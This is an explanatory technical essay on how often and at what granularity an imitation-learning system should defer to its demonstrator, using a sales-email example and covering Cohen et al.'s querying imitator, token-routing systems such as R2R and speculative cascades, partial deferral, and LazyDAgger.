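# How often an imitator should ask: deferring per token, per action, per step or per episode

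## What it means for an imitator to ask, and the units it can ask about

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to behave like a particular person or program from records of that behavior. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, list self-driving cars, helicopter flight and game-playing among its uses. They also give the usual reason for choosing it, that showing someone's behavior is often easier than writing down a score that would produce it. The system that learns is the imitator, and the person it learns from is the demonstrator. Some imitators can also ask, which means handing a decision back to the demonstrator when they are unsure what she would do next. Their designers have to decide how much behavior each hand-back covers, which could be a fragment of a word, one movement of a robot arm, a sentence, or a whole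 piece of work.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the example of a sales representative at a software company who deals with potential clients by email. Suppose she has 1,000 emails to answer, and her employer wants an imitator to answer them as she would. Each reply has 10 sentences of 20 tokens, or 200 tokens. (A token is a unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark.) Real replies vary in length, and a real model ends each one by producing a special end marker, but round figures keep the arithmetic easy.

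The imitator has to learn the representative's policy, which is a rule that takes the history (everything that has happened so far) and returns a probability for each thing she might do next. In Cohen and colleagues' notation, the history records each past step's action, the observation that followed, and a bit for whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose the action. The policy returns probabilities because people vary. Given the same email on two mornings, she might open her reply with "Thanks for getting in touch" on one and "Good to hear from you" on the other, and neither would be a mistake. A good imitator would use each opening about as often as she does. It aims to match her behavior, however good or bad she is at sales.

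### From tokens to whole replies

An action is whatever the imitator chooses at one step, so for a system that writes, each token is an action. A segment is a run of actions shorter than the whole task, such as a sentence. An episode is one complete task, and the horizon, written $H$, is the number of actions in it. For an email reply of 200 tokens, $H = 200$.

A language model deals in next tokens. Given the client's email and the reply so far, it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and those numbers already fix a probability for any longer stretch of text. The chance that the representative opens with "Good morning" is the chance that she starts with "Good", times the chance that "morning" follows once "Good" is on the page. If the first is 0.3 and the second 0.5, the phrase has probability 0.15. The same multiplication carries on to the end of the reply. With $z$ for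 the client's email and $a_1,\dots,a_H$ for the tokens of the reply,

$$p(a_1,\dots,a_H \mid z)=\prod_{h=1}^{H} p(a_h \mid z, a_1,\dots,a_{h-1}).$$

This is the chain rule of probability. It is exact and does not assume that tokens are independent, since each factor depends on everything before it. Foster and colleagues use it to treat writing as imitation learning, where each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. On that view, training a language model to predict the next token is already training it to imitate the people who wrote the training text.

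One can bracket the factors in any way. Grouping them by twenties gives a product over the sentences $s_1,\dots,s_{10}$,

$$p(\text{reply} \mid z)=\prod_{k=1}^{10} p(s_k \mid z, s_1,\dots,s_{k-1}),$$

where each sentence's probability is the product of its own 20 token probabilities. So a model that predicts tokens does not commit its designers to asking about tokens. They can read the same model at the level of a sentence or a reply.

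If every token in a 200-token reply had probability 0.9, each 20-token sentence would have probability $0.9^{20}$, about 0.12, and the whole reply $0.9^{200}$, about 7 in ten billion. The reply could still be a good one, because a 200-token email can be worded in so many ways that any one wording is wildly improbable, including the one the representative would have written. Designers therefore often use a score that adjusts for length. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) studies a small language model that picks actions in simulated households and mazes and passes the doubtful ones to a larger model. The paper turns the token probabilities of a proposed action into one number in three ways: the plain product, the perplexity (which averages over the length), and the mean entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability across possible tokens at each position,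 on average.

Listing the alternatives gets harder as the unit grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model can list the probability of every possible next token. But there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token sentences, so it can score only the few that someone has written or sampled.

Even the token is a modeling choice. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) writes the same product formula over characters and over subwords, and *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives equations for computing character-level probabilities from a token-level model. The same string can be divided into tokens in many ways, and its exact probability is the sum over all of them, but people usually score only one. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* that this shortcut changes the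 log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, and by more on text with long, complex words. For English business email, one can probably ignore the difference.

### What the representative would have to do

Suppose the imitator has written two sentences of a reply and has started a third with "We can offer you a discount of". It is unsure what the person it imitates would write next. If it asks her, what she has to do depends on the unit it asks about.

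| Unit | What she has in front of her | What she supplies | Most requests possible, per reply and in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The email and the reply so far, broken off mid-sentence | The next token, perhaps "10" | 200; 200,000 |
| Sentence | The email and the finished sentences | The next sentence, 20 tokens | 10; 10,000 |
| Rest of the reply | The email and the reply up to some point | Everything from that point on | 1; 1,000 |
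| Whole reply | The email | All 200 tokens | 1; 1,000 |
| Judgment on a draft | The email and a complete draft | Accept or reject | 1; 1,000 |

After she supplies a token or a sentence, the imitator takes over again and may soon ask for more help, but it does not resume if she finishes the whole reply. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, call this last case one-time deferral, and they include it because some experts cannot work in smaller pieces. Their example is a solver for the traveling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. The solver cannot name just the next city, but it can complete a tour that another program has begun. A person can supply any of the units in the table, although hardly anyone thinks in tokens.

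Judging a draft differs from the other tasks because the representative gives only a verdict and writes nothing herself. If she rejects the draft, someone still has to write the client a reply.

Where an episode begins and ends is also a choice. A single reply is a natural episode, but the client may write back, and the correspondence may run for months. Cohen and colleagues study a setting without episodes, in which neither the environment nor the demonstrator ever resets.

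### Queries, deferrals and abstentions

Researchers use overlapping words for what happens when a system is unsure. Rayan and Tewari, for instance, treat deferral, rejection and abstention as synonyms. For an imitator, separate words are useful because the arrangements they describe have different consequences for the client.

A query is a request to the demonstrator for a label. Sometimes the label is only added to the training data, as in DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). In one of their test problems, the learner's current policy steers a car in a racing game. A human expert labels each situation the car gets into with the steering she would have chosen, and the next policy trains on all the labelled data collected so far. The expert can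 steer for some share of the steps, but in the simplest version she drives only in the first round. In the sales office, the imitator would send its own reply to the client, and the representative would then write down what she would have said, only for use in training.

A deferral is a query whose answer the system uses in place of its own choice. Cohen and colleagues' imitator weighs several models of the demonstrator and asks when they disagree. Whenever it asks, it uses the demonstrator's action, so its queries are all deferrals. Piatrashyn and colleagues follow the same rule, with the larger model as the expert. Cohen and colleagues also describe earlier systems that ask for the demonstrator's suggestion but do not always follow it, so that the learner sees a wider range of situations.

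Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, distinguish two kinds of request by when the answer arrives. They call an algorithm query-agnostic if its action at a step does not depend on the answer to that step's query, as if it saw the answer only after acting. In their model of avoiding catastrophe, the answer comes before the action. Their algorithm for that model makes both kinds of request. It asks for help in unfamiliar states and copies the mentor's action. When the state is familiar, it follows its own default choice but occasionally requests a label to learn from.

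An imitator that abstains withholds its output, and there may be nothing to replace it. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as refusal to answer, ranging from an outright "I don't know" to a hedged half-answer. In its formal definition, the decision depends on the prompt and the complete response, so the unit is the whole answer. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), abstaining often means falling back on a default ranking or withholding an automated step, whereas learning to defer usually involves a human expert who can take over from the model. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in companies, likewise counts human review as part of the operating policy being evaluated. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) discusses three neighboring fields that roughly match the three arrangements: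 active learning (choosing which labels to request), learning to defer, and selective classification, where the learner may decline to predict.

A guarantee about behavior at run time, such as that the system will rarely send an email the representative would never have sent, requires deferral, meaning that her answer must arrive before the action takes effect and the system must act on it. A label that arrives after the email has gone cannot prevent that email. It can support a guarantee about the policy that training eventually produces, which is what Ross and colleagues prove, in a setting where the learner can start over after its mistakes.

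Abstention can support a guarantee about the emails that are sent. Selective generation, in which a system releases an answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, gives this kind of guarantee. It doesn't cover the client who gets no reply. Failing to reply is also a failure of imitation, unless the representative wouldn't have replied either. In a moving car, abstention isn't possible, because leaving the wheel alone still affects where the car goes.

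### Drafts and executed actions

The client doesn't see an email until somebody sends it. Before then, the imitator can write all 200 tokens, a second program can score them, and the representative can delete the fourth sentence. Early tokens still matter because later ones build on them, so after "a discount of 40" the next sentences will explain a 40% discount. But deleting any of this text wastes only some computing and perhaps some reading time. Designers can therefore put off the decision about whether to ask until a sentence, or the whole reply, is complete.

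Executed actions allow no such delay. Piatrashyn and colleagues contrast static text generation with their simulated environments, where stepping onto a lava tile or picking up the wrong object can immediately ruin the episode. Ross and colleagues point out that even when a mistake doesn't ruin the episode, the learner may then face observations unlike anything in the demonstrations, and so err again. Plaut and colleagues care most about errors that no later performance can make up for, such as a car crash. Sending an email is also an executed action. Cohen and colleagues chose the sales representative because nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and they doubt that any simulation could predict what clients will want.

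The chain rule also helps less when the environment responds. Within a draft, the state after each token is just the old text plus that token. Over a correspondence of several emails, the probability of the whole exchange includes factors for what the client writes, and an imitator of the representative has no model of the client. Foster and colleagues write out the general version of this product. The environment's factors drop out of training because they do not depend on the policy, but forecasting an entire exchange requires them. The imitator can score its next reply given the history so far, but not next month's reply, which follows client emails that have not been written yet.

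For both text and physical actions, a designer who wants to see the output before deciding whether to ask can wait only as long as the system can hold that output back. A command that an agent writes for a computer is a draft until the computer runs it. A chatbot that shows each word as it writes has almost no draft to hold back. Once the output can no longer be held back, the remaining options are to ask action by action or to decide from the opening situation alone whether a human should take the whole task.

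The choice of unit then depends on what counts as an error, which might be a token the representative would never have written, a false sentence, or a reply she would not have signed. It also depends on how many queries result and how much of her time they take, since a request for "10" and a request for a 200-token email each count as one query. Finally, it depends on what the learner can conclude from her answer. An answer of "10" is a single sample of what she does at one point in one email, while a rejected draft doesn't show which of its 200 tokens was at fault.

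## The case for asking before each token or action

In the discount example, the imitator may offer 40% where the sales representative would have offered 10%, and the client may accept. If the imitator asks before it writes the number, she types "10", and it continues from text that she could have written herself. Asking at the smallest unit has two claimed advantages. It gets help just before a wrong choice, when help is most useful because everything afterwards builds on that choice. It also avoids asking the representative for the whole reply, which would waste nearly all of her work if she has nothing to add to the other 199 tokens.

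Both claims are more persuasive if the choices that matter are rare. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, counted them for two language models, a small one with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a large one with 32 billion. They went through 7.6 million tokens that the large model had written and found that the small model would have chosen a different next token 10.8% of the time. Many of those differences were harmless, like "let us" for "let's". A third model judged that the small model's choice changed the meaning or logic of the sentence for only 4.9% of all tokens.

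But when each model answered questions from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, their final answers differed on 45% of the questions. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a few crucial tokens where the models differ and that later text builds on. At the same rate, a 200-token email would still contain about ten such tokens.

### How the imitator decides to ask

Cohen and colleagues develop an algorithm, with proofs, based on asking before each action. Their imitator starts with a list of candidate policies, each a possible model of the demonstrator. Each model has a prior weight, which is its plausibility before any data, and the weights add up to 1. The list can be infinite as long as one can number its members. For example, it could contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs.

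Before each action, the imitator works out how plausible each model now is. Write $w_t(\pi)$ for the weight of a model $\pi$ just before step $t$, and $h_{<t}$ for the history up to then. If the demonstrator chooses the action at that step, $a_t$, the weight becomes

$$w_{t+1}(\pi)=\frac{w_t(\pi)\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\sum_{\pi'}w_t(\pi')\,\pi'(a_t\mid h_{<t})}.$$

A model gains weight when it gave the demonstrator's choice a higher probability than the weighted average of all the models did. When the imitator chooses for itself, the weights stay as they are, because otherwise it would be treating its own guesses as evidence about the demonstrator.

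It then sorts the models by weight and keeps a top set. The set includes a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The designer picks $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\alpha$ includes less plausible models.

Next, for each possible action, the imitator looks up the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. It takes the action with that probability. The lowest values usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator spends what is left over on a query. The query probability is therefore

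$$\theta_q(h_{<t})=1-\sum_{a}\;\min_{\pi'\in\text{top set}}\pi'(a\mid h_{<t}).$$

In the discount example, three models hold 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 of the weight, and $\alpha=0.05$. The third model is excluded because 0.01 is less than 0.05 times the total weight of 1. The other two predict the next token as follows.

| Next token | Model A | Model B | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
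| "15" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "20" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The imitator writes "10" with probability 0.2, "15" with probability 0.3 and "20" with probability 0.1, and it asks the representative with probability 0.4. If it asks and she answers "10", the ratio of model A's weight to model B's rises from about 2.4 to about 7.2, because A gave that answer three times the probability that B did. Model B will count for less the next time a discount comes up, but it stays in the top set until its weight falls much further.

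This rule makes the imitator ask when its models disagree, not whenever the next token is hard to predict. If every top model agrees that the representative opens half of her emails with "Thanks" and half with "Good", the lowest values add up to 1, so the imitator picks one of those words at random without asking. A rule that asked whenever the next token was uncertain would keep interrupting her over a choice she makes at random.

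Taking the minimum also makes the imitator cautious. If the true policy is in the top set, the imitator on its own never takes an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If any model in the top set gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own. Cohen and colleagues' later theorems about keeping unlikely disasters unlikely start from this property.

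### What the theorems promise

All of the theorems assume realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy, $\pi^d$, is one of the models on the list. Write $w$ for its prior weight and $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the number of possible actions. Theorem 1 limits the asking:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_q(h_{<t})^3\right]\;\le\; S,\qquad S=|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

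Cohen and colleagues describe this as convergence to zero "in mean cube". If the query probability at each step is cubed and the cubes are added up over an endless run, the average total is finite. The query probability therefore can't stay above any fixed level, such as 10%, forever, but it can shrink slowly. If it were $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and would never stop asking altogether.

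The cube arises because the imitator learns only by asking. Cohen and colleagues first consider a learner that sees every action, and show that the squares of the leftover probability add up to at most $S$ on average. Their imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only with probability $\theta_q$, so each square is multiplied by another factor of $\theta_q$. One of the three factors of $1/\alpha$ comes from the size of the top set, which can contain up to $1/\alpha$ models. The other two come from squaring a model's error in the proof, since a model that holds only a fraction $\alpha$ of the weight can be wrong by about $1/\alpha$ times as much as the average that includes it.

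An imitator could ask rarely and still be wrong, so Theorem 2 concerns whether the true policy is among the models it consults:

$$P\left(\pi^d\text{ is in the top set at every step}\right)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true policy's weight, which starts at $1/w$. The demonstrator's answers never raise this reciprocal on average, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. As long as it stays below $1/\alpha$, the true policy is in the top set.

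Theorem 3 then says that the imitator comes to behave like the demonstrator. Write $E$ for the event in Theorem 2 and $\pi^i_\alpha(0,a\mid h_{<t})$ for the probability that the imitator takes action $a$ without asking. If $\alpha<w$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\sum_{a}\left|\pi^i_\alpha(0,a\mid h_{<t})-\pi^d(a\mid h_{<t})\right|\right)^3\;\middle|\;E\right]\;\le\;\frac{S}{1-\alpha/w}.$$

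This follows directly from Theorem 1. When the true policy is in the top set, the total gap between the imitator's own probabilities and hers equals the query probability, so the gap goes to zero as the query probability does. In the discount example, if model A is right, the only gap is the 0.4 missing from "10", and the imitator asks with probability 0.4.

Cohen and colleagues point out that neither result would be interesting alone, because an imitator could match its demonstrator perfectly by always asking, or satisfy any limit on queries by never asking.

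Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses. Realizability is often unrealistic, since no list of programs is likely to contain an exact model of a real sales representative, and they leave the case of a merely close model to later work. The designer must also set $\alpha$ below $w$, preferably by a few orders of magnitude, without knowing $w$. Because $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, the limit $S$ grows at least as fast as the fourth power of $1/w$. They don't know whether a better rate is possible.

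They argue informally for a remedy in which the imitator could begin with a long run of queries and the designer could treat the weights at the end of that run as the new prior. If half the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single answer nearly doubles the weight of the true policy. The remedy hardly helps if each wrong model departs from the truth only once, at a different step, because each answer then eliminates only one model.

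### A travel agency with three fussy clients

The paper also includes a small simulation in which a woman at a travel agency arranges restaurants for three clients. At each timestep, at most one client needs a restaurant. When one does, she tells a colleague yes or no on four features: vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and whether the place would look good on Instagram. For each client and feature, she says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 12 probabilities with three possible values each, so the imitator considers $3^{12}=531{,}441$ models.

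A client quits if the recommendations stop looking right, which happens once the recommendations so far fit some other set of four probabilities more than 100 times as well as the set the client wants. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after one restaurant without one. When the woman makes all the choices herself, clients hardly ever quit.

With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator asked her $486.75\pm52.63$ times in 32,768 timesteps, over 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client left in any run. A client needs a recommendation on only 3/8 of timesteps, or about 12,288 times per run, so she made about 4% of the recommendations and the imitator made the rest.

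The paper uses the state of one run at timestep 1,000 to show how cautious such a small $\alpha$ makes the imitator. Suppose the second client needs a restaurant, and the imitator considers answering no, yes, no, yes. The heaviest model gives that combination a probability of 0.222. Another model gives it 0.111, and the evidence makes that model about four million times less plausible. But one part in four million is far above one part in $10^{14}$, so the second model is still in the top set and the imitator uses 0.111.

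In this simulation, one "action" is a combination of four answers. The woman gives all four whenever the imitator asks, even if the models disagree only about Instagram. Cohen and colleagues therefore used a larger unit than the smallest available, and asking about each feature separately might have produced a different number of queries.

The theorems don't account for the small number of queries here. A limit on cubes implies a limit on the number of queries through Hölder's inequality, which for the first $T$ steps gives

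$$\sum_{t<T}\theta_q(h_{<t})\;\le\;T^{2/3}\left(\sum_{t<T}\theta_q(h_{<t})^3\right)^{1/3}.$$

The expected number of queries is the average of the left-hand side. Averaging both sides and applying Theorem 1 shows that it is at most $T^{2/3}S^{1/3}$. (The average of a cube root is never more than the cube root of the average.) Cohen and colleagues prove the same limit slightly differently, as a step towards a later theorem. Under this limit, the expected share of steps on which the imitator asks falls at least as fast as $T^{-1/3}$ once the run is long enough, so halving the upper bound on that share takes a run eight times as long.

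The following calculation is not from the paper. Suppose that all 531,441 models start with equal weight. There are 17 possible actions, counting "no recommendation", so $S$ is about $2.2\times10^{50}$. Its cube root is about $6\times10^{16}$, and $32{,}768^{2/3}$ is 1,024. Their product limits the average number of queries to about $6\times10^{19}$, in a run of 32,768 timesteps where the imitator asked about 487 times. The limit drops below one query per timestep only in runs of more than $2\times10^{50}$ timesteps. Choosing a different $\alpha$ doesn't make the limit useful for this run. Even $\alpha=1$, which is too large for Theorem 2 to guarantee anything, gives a limit of about 615,000 queries.

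Theorem 2 gives a much stronger guarantee with the same numbers. The chance that the true policy ever leaves the top set is at most $\alpha/w$, or about 5 in a billion. So for this example, the proofs give real assurance that the imitator will keep considering the true policy, but no assurance that it will rarely ask the woman. The evidence for rare questions comes from the simulation, where the true policy is on the list by design and nearly every recommendation helps to tell the models apart. Theorem 1's limit is probably so loose partly because it also has to cover lists of models that agree with the truth for a very long time before they differ from it.

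### Handing single tokens to a larger model

Engineers have built systems in which a small language model does most of the writing and defers individual tokens to a large model, which takes the demonstrator's place. Software can easily call the large model at any token. The designers want correct answers with less computation rather than imitation, so they don't care whether the wording is what the large model would have used. These systems provide evidence about how much of an expert's ability a small model can gain from a few well-chosen tokens.

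In the R2R system, a small network reads the small model's output at each step and estimates whether the token just chosen would change the course of the reasoning. If the estimate passes a threshold, the large model replaces that token and the small model continues. To train this network, Fu and colleagues found positions where the two models chose different tokens, had the large model finish the sentence from each choice, and asked a judge model whether the two sentences differed in substance. *CITER* (2025) describes a similar system in which the training label depends on the finished answer. The label favors the small model if its token still allows a correct answer, and the large model otherwise. Most tokens are labeled with a shortcut, by comparing them with a reference answer. Both systems hand off one token at a time, but their designers judged each token by the sentence or answer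 it led to.

That judgment matters. When Fu and colleagues retrained R2R's network to hand over every token on which the two models differed, including harmless differences, accuracy on AIME fell from 55% to 40%, even though the large model wrote slightly more of the text. It is less clear whether an imitator of the sales representative should ignore such differences, because writing "let us" rather than "let's" may be one of her habits.

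*RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the small model choose when to call a large model for help. At any token in its answer, the small model can write a special command with a number, and the large model then writes that many tokens, often more than one, before the small model takes over again. Huang, Zheng and colleagues trained the small model by trial and error on mathematics problems. It earned a bonus for solving a problem alone and a penalty for failing to call when only the attempts with help had succeeded.

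The table gives the main results. R2R's figures are averages over AIME, graduate-level science questions and coding problems, and the others are averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

| System | Tested by | Small and large model (parameters) | Tokens from the large model | Accuracy: small alone | Together | Large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | Fu and colleagues | 1.5 billion, 32 billion | 11–15% | 10% | 46% | 50% |
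| RelayLLM | Huang and colleagues | 1.7 billion, 8 billion | 1.07% | 42.50% | 49.52% | 54.12% |
| CITER | Huang and colleagues | 1.7 billion, 8 billion | 1.34% | 42.50% | 46.81% | 54.12% |

R2R and RelayLLM both kept about 92% of the large model's accuracy, but R2R's result is more impressive because its small model had only 20% of that accuracy on its own, compared with 79% for RelayLLM's. Some of RelayLLM's gain also came from training. The same small model, trained in a similar way but without access to the large model, reached 44.06% accuracy. Help on 1% of the tokens added more than five percentage points to that.

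Fu and colleagues also compared R2R with systems that send each whole question to a single model. Those systems averaged 29% to 31%, even though they used about two and a half times as many parameters per token as R2R. This is the most direct support here for the claim that the same amount of expert effort helps more when it is divided into small pieces. A hard question can contain many easy tokens, and a system that sends the whole question to the large model has to use that model for those tokens too.

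The smallest figures warrant some caution. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *TokenRouter*, which has the same lead author as R2R, that R2R can match the 32-billion-parameter model by using it for 5% of tokens, while a system that assigns whole questions must use it for about 40% of questions. In R2R's original tests, the large model wrote 11% to 15% of tokens, and accuracy was slightly below the large model's.

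### When the expert scores every token

A cascade runs a small model first and uses a large one for hard inputs. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) studies cascades that make this choice at every token. The simplest rule defers to the large model when the small model's most likely token has a probability below some threshold. But the large model may do no better on those tokens. A better rule compares the two models' expected errors, which requires the large model's probabilities at every token. If the large model had to compute these one token at a time, there would be no reason to use the small one.

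Their speculative cascades avoid this by having the small model draft a few tokens, say five, and the large model score them all at once, which is much faster than generating them. A deferral rule then determines, for each token, whether to follow the small model's probabilities or the large model's. The system keeps the draft up to the first rejected token, replaces that token, and starts a new draft from there. *Speculative cascades* (Narasimhan and Menon, 2025) illustrates the benefit with the question "Who is Buzz Aldrin?" The small model's draft starts with "Buzz", but the large model would have started with "Edwin". A speculative cascade can keep this good draft, whereas ordinary speculative decoding rejects it at the first token because it tries to reproduce the large model's output exactly.

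The best rule hands over a token when the small model's expected error exceeds the large model's by more than a cost, and the cost is proportional to

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q)=\sum_{v}\max\{0,\,p(v)-q(v)\}=1-\sum_{v}\min\{p(v),\,q(v)\},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the large and small models' probabilities for each token $v$. This distance is the chance that the system rejects a drafted token once it has decided to follow the large model. The right-hand form is also Cohen and colleagues' query probability when there are two models in the top set, so for models A and B in the discount example it is 0.4. The two systems compare different things, however. Cohen and colleagues' imitator compares two guesses about the demonstrator, and it can do so while she is out of the office. A speculative cascade compares the small model with the expert itself.

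In one set of tests, Narasimhan and colleagues paired a model of 77 million parameters with one of 800 million. Using a rule that also depends on which token was drafted, the pair matched the large model's quality at 1.85 times its speed on English-to-German translation, and at 1.89 and 1.18 times its speed on two summarization tasks. A plain token-by-token cascade, without drafting, ran at 1.03, 1.40 and 0.93 times the large model's speed, so it was slower than the large model alone on the last task. The speeds with drafting depend on an expert that scores every drafted token. A person in that role would have to read everything the imitator wrote and put a probability on each word.

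Even between machines, handing over single tokens can slow generation. In the *TokenRouter* paper, Fu and colleagues ran R2R's published code with four requests at a time. It produced about 90 tokens per second, while the large model alone produced 145. With one request at a time, R2R was faster. Much of the slowdown from frequent hand-offs occurs because requests wait for a busy model, and because ordinary serving software treats each returning request as new and has to look up the text it has already processed. Their own software keeps a paused request's state in memory so the model can resume it. With that and other changes, R2R reached about 245 tokens per second.

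## The case for asking about a sentence, a claim or the rest of a sequence

Software can reduce the work of a hand-off by keeping a paused request in memory, but the sales representative can't do this with an email she didn't write. Even to supply the "10" in the discount example, she has to stop what she is doing and read the client's email and the draft. She could then finish the sentence, and perhaps the whole reply, with little extra effort.

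The main argument for middle-sized units is that people write sentences and check claims, so they can readily answer requests of that size. Such requests also interrupt them less often than requests for each token, and they keep the parts of the reply that the imitator got right, which a request for the whole reply does not.

### Letting the expert finish

Rayan and Tewari compared deferring a single token, the rest of a sequence from some point on, and the whole sequence. In each case, a rejector (a rule or small network separate from the model that writes the text) decides what to hand to the expert.

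Their token-level rejector makes a decision at every position. Write $\hat y_j$ for the model's own token at position $j$ and $y$ for the correct output. The loss at that position is

$$\mathcal{L}_j=\begin{cases}\ell(y,\hat y_j) & \text{if the model's token stands}\\ c_j & \text{if the expert supplies the token,}\end{cases}$$

and the loss for the sequence is the average over all positions. In their summarization task, $\ell$ is 1 if the model's token appears nowhere in the reference summary and 0 if it does appear, while $c_j$ applies the same test to the expert's token. So asking helps only where the expert's token is in the reference and the model's isn't. This loss includes no charge for interrupting the expert.

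The one-time rejector makes a single choice, the position $j$ from which the expert writes everything. Position 1 hands over the whole task, and a position just past the end hands over nothing. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{one-time}}=\ell(y,\hat y_{<j})+\tilde c_j,$$

where the first term is the error in the part that the model wrote and the second is the cost of the expert's part. For summaries, Rayan and Tewari calculated the two terms together. They joined the model's opening to the expert's ending, measured how far the result fell short of the reference, and added a fee proportional to the number of tokens that the expert wrote. If the expert finishes a 20-token summary from token 11, the fee is half of what it would be for the whole summary.

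Neither loss is easy to minimize directly, because a small change in the rejector can flip a decision. Rayan and Tewari therefore trained on smoother substitutes. They proved that with unlimited data and a flexible enough rejector, minimizing each substitute also minimizes the loss it replaces.

For the summaries, a small language model, t5-small, condensed news articles into at most 20 tokens, and the larger t5-base was the expert. For the traveling salesman problem, a neural network proposed tours of 50 cities and an optimization program completed them. No human took part in either task.

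Rayan and Tewari compared the units by plotting each system's error against the number of tokens the expert supplied and measuring the area under the curve. The table shows how much smaller this area was for each system than for a rejector that hands over work at random. The standard deviations, in brackets, are over five runs with 100 test examples each.

| What the expert supplies | Summaries | Tours |
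|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 7.63% (0.93) | Not tested |
| The rest of the sequence | 2.35% (4.03) | 11.52% (2.41) |
| The whole sequence (best of several rules) | 0.35% (3.50) | 6.23% (2.14) |
| Best possible choice | 15.48% (1.50) | 100% |

On the tours, deferring from a chosen point onward beat deferring the whole problem, though Rayan and Tewari call the gain marginal. On the summaries, the improvement from deferring once is smaller than its standard deviation. The appendix gives a less variable figure for a rejector with the same average area, 2.50% with a standard deviation of 0.80, so the improvement is small but may well be real.

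Single tokens did best on the summaries, but the comparison is not a fair test of larger units. The token-level rejector was a recurrent network, which carries information from one token to the next, and it saw only articles with summaries of fewer than 15 words. The one-time rejector was a much simpler network that saw summaries of up to 20 words. When Rayan and Tewari gave the token-level rejector a simpler network too, its improvement fell to 4.07%. The measure also favors single tokens because it counts only how many tokens the expert supplies, so ten requests for one token count the same as one request for ten. That is reasonable when the expert is t5-base, but not when it is a person.

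The one-time rejector did better on summaries when it could hand over at fewer positions. It improved on random deferral by 2.50% with four allowed positions, but by only 1.17% with all 21. Rayan and Tewari explain this by treating each position as a separate expert. Handing over at token 11 or token 12 usually gives much the same summary, so the extra positions add little, yet the rejector still has to learn to choose among them. Their upper limit on how much the rejector can lose from limited training data includes the number of positions minus one, multiplied by a sum with one term per position. If those terms are all equal, that part of the limit is 35 times as large for 21 positions as for four.

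The tours provide much weaker support for coarse grids. The improvement rose from 6.13% with five positions to 11.52% with 45, and the drop to 10.95% with all 51 is well within the noise. Rayan and Tewari's main results also use the best grid for each task, which probably overstates the one-time method's performance slightly.

A simpler method is to hand over at the token where the model is least confident. This did worse than random deferral on both tasks, by 1.5% on summaries and 4.4% on tours. The chosen token may be a harmless choice of words, or it may come after the mistake that mattered. A designer who wants the representative to finish replies would therefore need a rejector trained on examples of the representative finishing them from different points, which would take a lot of the representative's time. Rayan and Tewari could generate their examples in a couple of hours because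 their expert was a program.

They didn't test sentences as a unit, though they suggest rejecting a contiguous part of a sequence as future work. The comparison therefore leaves out the unit that seems to suit the sales representative best.

### Stretches of human control

Robotics researchers have tested a unit of deferral closer to a sentence, in which a person controls the robot for several actions and then hands control back. The difficulty is deciding when the person's turn should end.

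SafeDAgger, an earlier system, trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's next action would differ from the human's by more than a threshold. The human has control whenever the classifier predicts that it would. When the difference is close to the threshold, control can switch back and forth every few actions.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) changed the rule for handing back control. The human still takes over when the classifier predicts a difference above the first threshold. Once she is in control, the system compares her actions with what the robot would have done, and returns control only when the measured difference falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. During training, the system also adds random noise to the human's actions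 to show the robot a wider range of situations.

In three simulated walking and running tasks, where a trained program stood in for the human, LazyDAgger switched control 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger, and the robots performed as well or better.

The test with a real robot and a real person is more relevant to deferral, because the robot wasn't learning and the person's actions were used only to complete the task. The robot had to smooth crumpled fabric, line it up and fold it into a triangle. When the system asked for help, the person clicked on an image to show where to grasp the fabric and where to pull it. Each system had ten trials.

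| | No help | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Switches of control, both directions | None | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | None | 34 | 43 |
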